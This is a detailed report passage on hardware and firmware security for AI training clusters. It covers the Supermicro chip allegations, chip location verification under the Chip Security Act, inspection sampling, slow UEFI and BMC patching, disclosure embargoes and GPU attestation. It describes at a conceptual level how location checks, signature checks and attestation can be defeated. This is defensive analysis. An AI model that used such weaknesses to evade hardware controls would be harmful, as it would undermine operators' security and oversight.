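The best-known claim of tampering with server boards comes from Bloomberg Businessweek. In October 2018 it reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips, disguised as another type of component, on Supermicro boards during manufacture in China (Meyer 2018, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). The boards had allegedly reached Apple, Amazon and US military and intelligence agencies. According to Bloomberg, Amazon found the chips in 2015 while considering whether to buy Elemental Technologies, a video-software company that used the servers (summarised in AIwire's *Bloomberg*, 2018). Amazon, Apple, Supermicro and the Chinese government all denied the story.

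The denials were unusually detailed. Apple told Congress that it had investigated repeatedly and that its security tools constantly scanned for the outgoing traffic such a chip would cause. "Nothing was ever found," it wrote in a letter quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). This is good evidence against chips that were sending data to China, but weaker evidence against dormant ones. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, as CyberScoop reported in *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*, but neither agency said it had examined any boards.

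Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test its products. In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found no malicious hardware in a representative sample, which included the type of board shown in the article, boards bought by the companies named in it, and newer boards. A source told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co, an investigations company (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). The result is evidence against large-scale tampering, but Supermicro paid for the review, and a clean sample can't rule out a few boards altered for particular customers.

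Bloomberg stood by its story and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the original claim plausible but didn't believe it. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) argued that if someone had added chips to boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip in the eight years since, which strengthens his first argument. His second suggests that a buyer who worries only about extra chips could miss easier attacks, such as altered firmware, which needs no extra part. As the dispute illustrates, supply-chain threats are hard to detect and also hard to verify once someone alleges them, a difficulty Krebs on Security (2018) raised when the story came out.

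### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

The Supermicro case involved American companies buying boards made in China, but China has also questioned the security of American hardware. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Its statement cited unnamed American AI experts and gave no technical evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the statement said these experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator did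 not show that Nvidia had built them into the H20.

Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a built-in way to disable a chip would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who discovered it could use it. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that deliberately gave the US government a way in. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia distinguishes such hardware from optional software that customers control, like tools that monitor a GPU's performance.

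Customers have no good way to check the denial. They can't see Nvidia's designs or most of its firmware, and only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its chips. Even if the H20 has no kill switch today, Nvidia could in principle add one in an update, and customers would have to choose between installing the update and going without security fixes.

Politics affected both sides' behaviour. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of H20s there, so neither the accusation nor the denial is strong evidence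 on its own.

### Location checks on exported chips

The Chinese statement also mentioned US lawmakers who want exported chips to reveal their location. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of accelerators into China. By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, said that senators would add the bill to the annual defence bill.

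On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

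The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department can choose any one of about four kinds of mechanism. A July draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) lists audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, location checks by "ping", and other methods the department approves. An American developer with a site abroad might therefore meet the requirement with paperwork and audits, if the final rules keep those options.

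A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can't be further away than

distance = 300 km × (reply time in milliseconds) / 2

A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, which rules out mainland China. The chip is probably much closer, because signals travel more slowly in cables than light does in a vacuum. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. Engineers have demonstrated this timing method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*,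 published earlier by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found it the most promising approach.

The key is the weak point, because if smugglers extract it, a computer near the landmark server can answer for a chip that is somewhere else (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The most thorough assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks are affordable and would produce useful leads, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It favours combining pings with physical inspections to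 follow up suspicious results.

The chip industry has been less consistent about feasibility. In March 2026 its American trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

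Critics and supporters of the bill disagree about whether such a feature would make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that it would create vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, also expects it to do more harm than good. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and geofencing (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring these mechanisms, so manufacturers would still be free to add them.

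Location reporting gives an outsider far less power than a kill switch, but any program that answers messages from outside can contain a flaw. The harm depends on where the program runs. If it runs as ordinary software on the node, the operator can restrict or update it like any other monitoring tool. A flaw in the accelerator's firmware, however, could expose every chip of that design, probably including those in American data centres, because makers have little reason to build a separate version for domestic customers. A central list of chip locations would also be valuable to an attacker.

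Accelerators at the most secure sites could not answer a landmark server, because the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the training network to have no connection to outside networks. If such a site were abroad, it would have to rely on audits or certificates.

### Supply-chain controls in the SL5 draft

For most of its hardware supply-chain requirements, the draft refers to SP 800-161, guidance from the US standards agency NIST on managing risks from suppliers. Several of these controls rely on contracts and record-keeping. The developer keeps an inventory of its suppliers that lists what each provides and how critical it is. If a supplier is later found to be compromised, the developer can use the inventory to identify which systems to examine, provided that it is detailed enough to connect suppliers with particular machines. Security requirements also have to "flow down":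 a server maker that accepts them must impose the same ones on the companies that supply its boards, chips and firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want the developer to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers as well, which would be difficult because the server maker may regard the names of its suppliers as a trade secret.

The draft also calls for varied suppliers where feasible, so that no single company's failure or compromise affects everything. However, each added supplier is another company to check, and developers have little choice of supplier for several critical parts. According to CSIS, TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. It makes accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so a developer that buys chips from several of these companies still depends heavily on one foundry. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside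 the accelerators, and Aspeed supplies the chip in most BMCs. Where there is no alternative supplier, the draft calls for developers to compensate with other measures. One possibility is the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government vets chip factories, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the accelerators to check that the CPU can't read protected accelerator memory, that attestation works, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a missing or broken security feature, but would probably miss a Trojan like the one from Michigan, which does nothing until it receives its trigger. So the draft also requires makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues write that an attacker with access at that stage could add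 backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

Hardware is physically inspected before first use and at intervals afterwards. The draft lists X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical tests as methods. It also lists reasons to inspect, such as new packaging, a different factory or a different seller. To keep out counterfeits, the developer buys only from companies on an approved list.

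These controls suit a developer that buys its own machines, but a developer that rents from a cloud company has to persuade the provider to carry them out. Buyers also have to ask for new hardware features years in advance, because the maker can't add them once the chip's design has gone to the foundry.

### How many machines to inspect

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 new machines, 10 of which someone has tampered with, and the operator inspects 300 at random. Each tampered machine has a 3% chance of being in the sample and a 97% chance of escaping. The chance that all ten escape is about

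0.97¹⁰ = 0.74

so the operator finds at least one about 26% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the operator has to inspect a share *f* of the machines for which (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05. That gives *f* = 0.26, or about 2,600 machines. The result depends strongly on how many machines the attacker altered:

| Tampered machines among 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
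|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect tampering with a whole production run, but it will probably miss a single server that an agency alters on its way to a customer. One compromised node is enough to carry out several of the attacks on a training run.

The figures are also correct only if inspecting a tampered machine always reveals the tampering. If inspectors detect it only half the time, 300 inspections have about a 14% chance of finding at least one of ten tampered machines, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 5,200 inspections. If they detect it a quarter of the time, even inspecting all 10,000 machines once gives only a 94% chance. The detection rate for Trojans inside a chip may be close to zero unless the inspector takes the chip apart. Taking it apart gives information about other chips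 made from the same masks, but not about later tampering with an individual server.

A mixed fleet requires more inspections than a uniform one. A clean Dell board is no evidence that a Supermicro board is clean, because different people assembled it from different parts in another factory. The inspector needs a separate reference for each model, and the operator needs a separate random sample from each model and supplier. Suppose the 10,000 machines consist of eight kinds, with 1,250 of each, and an attacker has altered one machine of each kind. The operator has to inspect 95% of a given kind, or about 1,190 machines, to have a 95% chance of finding the altered one. That comes to about 9,500 inspections for all eight kinds. A uniform fleet with eight altered machines would need only about 3,100, because finding any one of them would show that the common source was suspect.

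If the operator can inspect only 300 machines, dividing the inspections equally means checking 37 or 38 of each kind. If one machine of a given kind has been tampered with, the operator then has a 3% chance of finding it. It may be better to inspect more machines from suppliers that have recently changed a factory or shipping route, or whose parts give access to the whole server, such as the BMC. The operator should still choose some machines at random, since an attacker who can predict the choices can tamper with the other machines.

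## Why does a firmware fix take months to reach every machine?

Even a server that nobody has tampered with arrives with flaws in its firmware, and the operator usually can't correct them. Several companies each have to adapt a fix to their own products, test it and sign it before it reaches the operator, who then has to take every affected node out of service to install it. Anthropic estimates that a critical UEFI fix takes 6 to 12 months or more to reach deployed hardware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The flaw is usually public for most of that time.

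### An 18-year-old flaw in start-up code

Most hardware makers build their UEFI from EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. On 22 October 2026, TianoCore published an advisory about a flaw in EDK II, CVE-2026-97631, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

The flaw is in the code for network booting, which lets a server load its operating system from another machine instead of its own drive. Operators boot this way when they set up many new servers at once, or wipe and reinstall old ones. An attacker who can reach a server over the network while it starts can overwrite part of its memory without a password. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the attacker can always crash the machine before the operating system loads. Running their own code is harder because they have to know exactly which firmware build the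 machine uses.

In a lab, Google's engineers ran code on a vulnerable machine, disabled the firmware's signature checks in memory, and started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still on. On a training node, the same attack would give an attacker control beneath the operating system.

The exposure lasts from a few seconds to a few minutes per boot, and the attacker has to be on the local network, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*. The Linux company Red Hat says that machines already running and machines that boot from their own drives are not exposed in this way. That leaves new nodes, nodes being reinstalled, and clusters whose nodes load their operating system over the network at every start.

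In a large fleet, however, brief exposures add up. If each of 2,000 nodes takes two minutes to boot over the network once a month, and no two boots overlap, some node is exposed for about 67 hours a month, or 9% of the time. An attacker who already controls another machine on that network can wait for one of these boots.

Google and Anthropic traced the flaw to April 2008. Earlier reports had called it 16 years old because they counted from November 2010, when developers copied the faulty code into the part that handles IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. Maintainers had revised the code four times since 2008, auditors had reviewed it, and other projects had fuzzed it, feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs to see what broke. In January 2024 the French security company Quarkslab published nine other flaws it had found in the same package during what it called a "cursory inspection".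 The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore put it at the top of its list of unmaintained packages.

Two AI systems found the flaw independently. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at the result, that system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. An unreleased Anthropic research model found the flaw in early September by reading the code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions for older releases and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers checked. By the companies' dates, the two discoveries were about four months apart, although Faisal describes them as weeks apart.

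By 2 December nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw. A statistical model from the security association FIRST gave a 1.7% chance of one in the following 30 days, which seems low beside a severity of 9.5. The two numbers measure different things, since severity describes how bad an attack could be and how easy it is to carry out, and does not predict whether anyone will try. A small monthly risk also grows over a slow rollout. If it stayed at 1.7%, the chance of at least one attack within a year would be

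1 − 0.983¹² = 0.19

or about 19%. The real figure could be higher, since ThreatRoundup counts three public code collections that contain supposed exploits, though it warns that fake ones are common.

### From shared source code to a running node

TianoCore merged the correction into EDK II on 15 October and included it in a stable release in late November. *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* (Reyes, 2026) reports that TianoCore's advisory still listed no patched version after that release, and that the release notes didn't mention the flaw. The advisory also named only the development version of 14 September as affected, according to EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026), while the entry in the public catalogue of flaws lists stable releases up to August 2026 as affected. Someone who read only the advisory could have concluded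 that a server with an older, stable version was safe.

The next companies in the chain are AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which turn EDK II into commercial firmware and sell it to server makers (ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) names all three as users of the code). Their products often contain older versions of EDK II to which they have made many changes. An engineer therefore has to transfer the fix to the old code and check that it works there, rather than just swap in the new release.

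Each server maker then adds the corrected code to the UEFI of every affected board, tests it with the processors and accelerators that the board supports, and signs the result. HPE was fairly quick. Its fixed versions for several server families have build dates of 11 to 13 November, four weeks after the correction entered EDK II and three weeks after the advisory. Others were still working through their products in early December:

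| Company or project | Status in early December 2026 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| EDK II | Merged on 15 October, in the November stable release | Firmware companies and server makers had to adopt it |
| Microsoft's Project Mu, a variant of EDK II | Fixed on 26 October | Makers that use Project Mu had to adopt it |
| HPE | Fixed versions for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, Synergy, Apollo and Alletra | Operators had to install them |
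| Supermicro | Fixed versions for some boards; for many older boards, only on request | Operators had to find each model, and ask for some fixes |
| AMD | Refers customers to their hardware maker | The hardware maker had to supply the fix |
| Amazon Linux | Version 2 fixed on 30 October; version 2023 not affected | Operators had to update virtual machines |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable Debian releases unfixed; Ubuntu still evaluating | Both had to release a fix |

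The Linux entries could mislead an operator because Linux companies distribute a version of EDK II for virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. Updating it protects the virtual machines but leaves the physical server's UEFI unchanged, so a scan that checks only installed software packages could wrongly report the node as fixed.

A developer that rents its nodes also has to wait for the provider, which decides when to install the update. Some rental providers run badly outdated software. A developer with six providers is fully protected only when the slowest one has installed it.

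Another UEFI firmware flaw from 2026 was hard to track because Insyde, Cisco and Gigabyte listed it under three different catalogue numbers, and Cisco described its own case as a variation. An operator with servers from several makers has to know that all three numbers concern related problems. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of flaws, notified makers on 8 April. Gigabyte's statement is dated three months later, on 8 July, the day the flaw became public. Gigabyte blamed a module in AMI's firmware, but Insyde, according to CERT/CC, believed the mistake came from TianoCore's code. Insyde also said that most devices with its firmware lack the component in question and were not affected. Knowing which company wrote a board's firmware is not enough to tell whether the board is vulnerable.

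Fixes can be slow even when there is no server board to test. TianoCore reserved a CVE number for a different EDK II flaw in March 2025 and published the details that December, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2296* (2025). Red Hat opened its own record, *Bug 2420637 (CVE-2025-2296)* (2025), about an hour after publication, but released its fix for the virtual-machine firmware in its newest system more than five months later, on 19 May 2026 (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:18465* (2026)). Red Hat only had to prepare a software package, so some of the delay in firmware fixes probably comes from how companies rank and schedule their work rather than from hardware testing.

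### Flaws in the baseboard management controller

Fixes for BMCs go through a similar chain, and in at least one case attackers started using a flaw while the fix was still spreading. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface could skip the login and then control the server, install malicious firmware or permanently damage the hardware. Eclypsium confirmed that several machines were vulnerable, including the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight AI accelerators.

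AMI had given the server makers a fix on 11 March, a week before Eclypsium publicly disclosed the flaw. Asus released its updates in April. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. CISA named no victims or attackers, so the scale of the attacks is unclear. At that point, only 106 days had passed since AMI's fix, and Anthropic's estimate for UEFI fixes starts at six months. If BMC updates spread at a similar pace, many servers were still vulnerable.

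Operators normally keep BMCs on a separate management network, which would have stopped outsiders from using this flaw, but surveys have found BMCs that anyone on the internet can reach. The separate network protects less once an attacker is inside it, because many servers' BMCs share it.

A fix can also be incomplete. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw that Nvidia's security researchers had found in how Supermicro's BMCs checked new firmware. The signature check partly relied on information inside the firmware it was checking, so a carefully altered version could pass. In September, the security company Binarly reported that it could get around the fix. It also reported a second flaw with a similar effect, which let an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust, the protected component on which the machine's other checks depend.

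An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use either flaw, but can then install firmware that survives a reinstalled operating system and new drives. Because such firmware can fake a successful update, installing the fix after an attack does not reliably remove it, and the operator may have to replace the board. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws. It released further updates, so operators who had installed the January fix had to update their servers again.

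The AMI flaw has a similar history. Eclypsium found it while studying AMI's fix for an earlier login flaw. Security researchers often check a recent fix for related mistakes, and attackers can do the same.

Nvidia's offensive-security team, which attacks products to improve them, studied widely used BMC firmware and reported 18 flaws and nine working exploits. The exploits are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because many flaws are impractical to use. However, the team had expertise and equipment that most criminals lack, and other makers' BMCs may have more or fewer flaws.

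### Installing an update during a training run

Before updating a node, an operator normally has to drain it, which means the scheduler gives it no new work and waits for its current work to finish. Nodes regularly become free on a cluster that runs many small jobs, but a large training run can occupy every node for weeks. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than two months, so an operator who waited for such a run to end could leave a known flaw in place for that long.

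Updating each node only when it breaks down would avoid taking working nodes out of service, but it would be too slow. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training. Even if each had involved a different one of the 2,048 nodes, only about 20% would have received the update in that time.

The alternative is to stop the run on purpose. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 nodes with eight accelerators each, and an update takes 45 minutes per node including restarts. The cost in lost computing is

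2,000 × 8 × 0.75 hours = 12,000 accelerator-hours

before any testing. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that is $36,000, which is small for a developer with billions of dollars of computing commitments.

The cost stays this low only if the operator updates all the nodes at once. If the new firmware has a serious fault, all 2,000 nodes may then fail together. Operators therefore usually update a few nodes first, wait, and continue in groups. Suppose the fleet has 40 spare nodes. The operator can update those, swap them into the run, update the 40 that come out, and repeat this 50 times. If each swap stops the run for ten minutes, the 50 swaps cost

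50 × 16,000 × (10/60) hours = about 133,000 accelerator-hours

or eleven times as much as stopping once. Software that can replace machines without a long halt, like Google's for Gemini 2.5, would make this much cheaper.

Updating machines in groups also mixes firmware versions within one job. Training software depends on the job's accelerators, drivers and fabric cards working together, and engineers have usually tested only certain combinations of versions. A mismatch may cause an obvious failure when nodes first try to connect. It can also make some nodes slightly slower than others, which slows the whole synchronous run.

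An update can also slow every node. If new firmware made the whole run 2% slower, 54 days of training on 16,000 accelerators would lose about 415,000 accelerator-hours, nearly 35 times as many as installing it would take. Worries about speed and stability probably delay updates more than the 45-minute installation does. Makers also often combine fixes with other changes, according to an Eclypsium podcast on BMC flaws, so an operator who needs to correct a few flaws has to accept and test a broad upgrade that may alter settings or cause compatibility problems.

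The amount of testing depends on how varied the fleet is. With four kinds of accelerator, three server boards and five firmware releases, there are

4 × 3 × 5 = 60

possible configurations. A real fleet may have fewer, since not every accelerator fits every board. Suppose each test takes two days. With one test node for each of the 12 pairs of accelerator and board, the operator needs ten days to work through the five releases. One more firmware release adds 12 configurations, and a fifth kind of accelerator adds 15. If the operator brings the whole fleet to a single release, only 12 remain, which is a good reason not to let old versions linger. But tests on single nodes can miss faults that appear only when thousands of nodes exchange results, and few operators can spare thousands of nodes for testing.

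If a problem appears after installation, rollback protection may stop the operator from going back to a version below the device's stored minimum. But leaving old versions usable is risky. CERT/CC describes a case in which the security company ESET found several old programs for starting Linux that had known flaws but still had valid signatures. They could run on fully updated machines because nobody had added them to the list of revoked programs.

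Some products let the operator install new firmware and raise the minimum version later. The operator can then watch a training run for a week or two before making the change permanent, but an attacker can still restore the old version during that time. For the most exposed parts, such as the BMC, it seems better to raise the minimum version immediately and accept the risk of being stuck with slow or unstable firmware. A trial period is easier to justify for an accelerator's firmware, which is usually harder for an outsider to reach and affects training speed more directly. A few hardware flaws, including some in memory chips, can't be removed by any update.

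### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Since a fix takes months to spread, people who find firmware flaws usually keep them secret at first. Under an embargo, the finder privately tells the maintainers and affected makers, and everyone agrees not to publish before a set date. Selected customers, such as large cloud companies, can also get early notice through early-warning programmes. The makers can then prepare and sign their updates before attackers learn of the flaw, and operators can plan when to stop their machines.

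HPE's fixed versions are dated about three weeks after the EDK II advisory. If makers had received a complete fix under embargo a month earlier, HPE might have had its updates ready on the day of publication, but operators would still have needed months to install them.

Embargoes also fail. ThreatRoundup writes that the EDK II flaw "leaked", and Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes Ars Technica calling it "botched". Embargoes are especially hard for open-source projects to keep because they normally fix code in public. TianoCore merged its fix a week before it published the advisory, so during that week anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out the flaw.

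AI makes such comparisons easier. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens embargoes. He wants projects to fix flaws and release new versions faster. EDK II's maintainers argue, according to ThreatRoundup, that keeping a flaw secret does little good when someone else's AI can easily find it. Anthropic also took Google's earlier discovery as a sign that others with similar tools could have found the flaw.

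The chance that a flaw stays hidden until it is fixed depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. If an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw independently, the chance that it stays hidden is 73% (0.9³) over three months and 28% (0.9¹²) over twelve. If the monthly chance is 1%, the twelve-month figure is 89%. Nobody knows the true rate. The EDK II flaw stayed out of public view for 18 years, and then two AI systems found it within about four months, so the rate has probably risen a great deal for flaws of this kind. Attackers with weaker models may need longer, since both systems belonged to companies with some of the world's best models, and one had not been released.

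Rediscovery is a strong argument against an embargo that lasts until most servers have the fix, which could take a year, but a weaker one against a few weeks of secrecy while makers prepare their updates. The case for publishing early also depends on whether operators can protect themselves without an update. For the EDK II flaw, they can turn off network booting where they don't need it and isolate the network on which they set up new machines. Operators who don't know about the flaw have little reason to do either, so early publication has a clear benefit. For Supermicro's signature-check flaws, operators can restrict access to the BMC, but only new firmware corrects the check, so publishing before the updates are ready mostly helps attackers.

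The industry has tried to keep short embargoes workable by organising them better. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to coordinate fixes for flaws in important open-source software. According to Akrites' *Open Letter* (2026), finding a serious flaw once took an expert weeks and now takes a machine minutes, and maintainers can't keep up. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites was due to start accepting reports that month of flaws found with AI. The EDK II flaw went through Akrites soon afterwards.

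Early-warning programmes favour their members. Akrites began with several of the largest AI developers and cloud companies, but its letter lists no neocloud, and none of AMI, Insyde, Phoenix, Dell, HPE or Supermicro, whose engineers have to build much of the firmware that servers run. Anthropic worked directly with several of these firmware and server vendors on the EDK II flaw. A developer that belongs to such a programme and also rents from a small provider could know about a flaw weeks before the provider does. The embargo may forbid the developer to warn the provider, even though the developer's training run depends on that provider's machines. Adding more companies would fix this, but each one could leak the flaw.

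Faster discovery also gives operators more updates to test and install. One host of Eclypsium's podcast argues that AI may speed up finding flaws more than repairing them. The Anthropic model both found the EDK II flaw and wrote a fix, so the bottleneck in this case was testing and installation, which take operators about as long for a flaw found by AI as for any other. If a fleet of 2,000 nodes needed one such update a month instead of one a year, the minimum downtime would rise from 12,000 to 144,000 accelerator-hours a year. With ten days of testing for each update, the test nodes would be busy a third of the time.

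## Can machines from different makers prove what they are running?

Machines can prove part of what they are running, but the method varies by maker. Altered firmware can fake a successful update, so the operator needs other evidence that a node runs the new version. Attestation can provide it, because the device signs a report of its firmware with a key that altered firmware should not be able to obtain. In a mixed fleet, these reports differ in format and leave out different parts of the machine. Researchers have also extracted some of the signing keys with cheap equipment.

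### From power-on to key release

Suppose a node asks to join a training run, and the developer keeps the keys to its checkpoints on a separate key server. The node gets those keys only if a program called the verifier accepts its report. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out much of this procedure for Nvidia's H100 accelerator from experiments, patents and talks, because Nvidia has published few specifications. With the key server added, it runs as follows:

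1. The GPU starts with code that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. This code is the root of trust, so nothing else checks it. It verifies the next piece of firmware and measures it, which means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes.
2. The chip derives an attestation key and certifies it with an identity key that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture.
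3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and 64 measurement records. An attacker can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether anyone has revoked the others.
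5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference measurements for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough to reject the GPU.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the checkpoint keys in a form that only this node can decrypt.

The GPU's verifier runs on the node's CPU, inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so that the host's administrators can't read it. The CPU therefore has to pass a similar check first, based on keys from Intel or AMD. A node with eight GPUs produces at least nine reports.

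Steps 4 and 5 use Nvidia's online services. An isolated site like those the SL5 draft describes would have to bring in copies of the reference files and revocation lists, and might accept a revoked device until the next revocation list arrived.

A valid report shows that the firmware is the published version, but the published version may have flaws. A server with the 18-year-old EDK II flaw would have matched its maker's reference measurements. The report still helps, because the key server can use it to refuse nodes that lack the fix.

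The measurements also describe the machine at start-up, so they would not show later changes to the weights like those in Eclypsium's demonstration. A chip altered before delivery can hold a genuine key, and a faulty chip with correct firmware still produces wrong gradients. An ordinary report does not show where a machine is or who has access to it.

### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines how one component gets certificates and signed measurements from another and how the two then agree on encryption keys. On the H100, the driver and the GPU derive all their later keys from one SPDM session. The standard lets each maker decide what its measurements cover and which values are good, so two devices that follow SPDM can still need different verifiers.

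DICE, from the Trusted Computing Group, ties a device's keys to its firmware. Each stage of start-up computes a secret for the next stage and then erases its own:

next secret = F(current secret, hash of the next firmware)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute an earlier secret from a later one. If someone changes the firmware, its hash changes and so does the secret. The device can then no longer sign with the key the verifier expects.

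Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in 2022 so that chip designers could build the same published circuits and firmware into CPUs, accelerators, network cards and drives. It uses DICE for its keys. Outsiders can inspect the design, which they can't do with most makers' own roots of trust. But a chip has to include Caliptra from the start, so it doesn't help with accelerators already in service.

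Together these standards could cover nearly every part of a node. In practice, CPUs and recent Nvidia GPUs have the most complete tools. Some DPUs, network cards and BMCs also support SPDM, but buyers have to check each model. Nvidia's tools can check the switches that link GPUs inside a server, but switches in the wider fabric often come from other companies and need separate tools.

The CPU's attestation report leaves out the BMC and UEFI partly because confidential computing assumes that an attacker already controls both. The CPU's protection is supposed to hold even then, but a 2026 attack on AMD servers, called Fabricked, showed that it can fail. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD treats the UEFI as untrusted but still relies on it to lock the settings that route data to memory. A malicious UEFI could leave them unlocked, and the host could then read protected memory and forge attestation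 reports. It therefore makes sense to check the UEFI and BMC separately, even if the CPU maker's design doesn't require it.

### What the four accelerator makers offer

Independent researchers have studied Nvidia's protection most closely, so a comparison partly reflects how much each company's design has come under scrutiny.

| Maker | Main protection relevant to accelerators | Who signs the report | Main limitation |
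|---|---|---|---|
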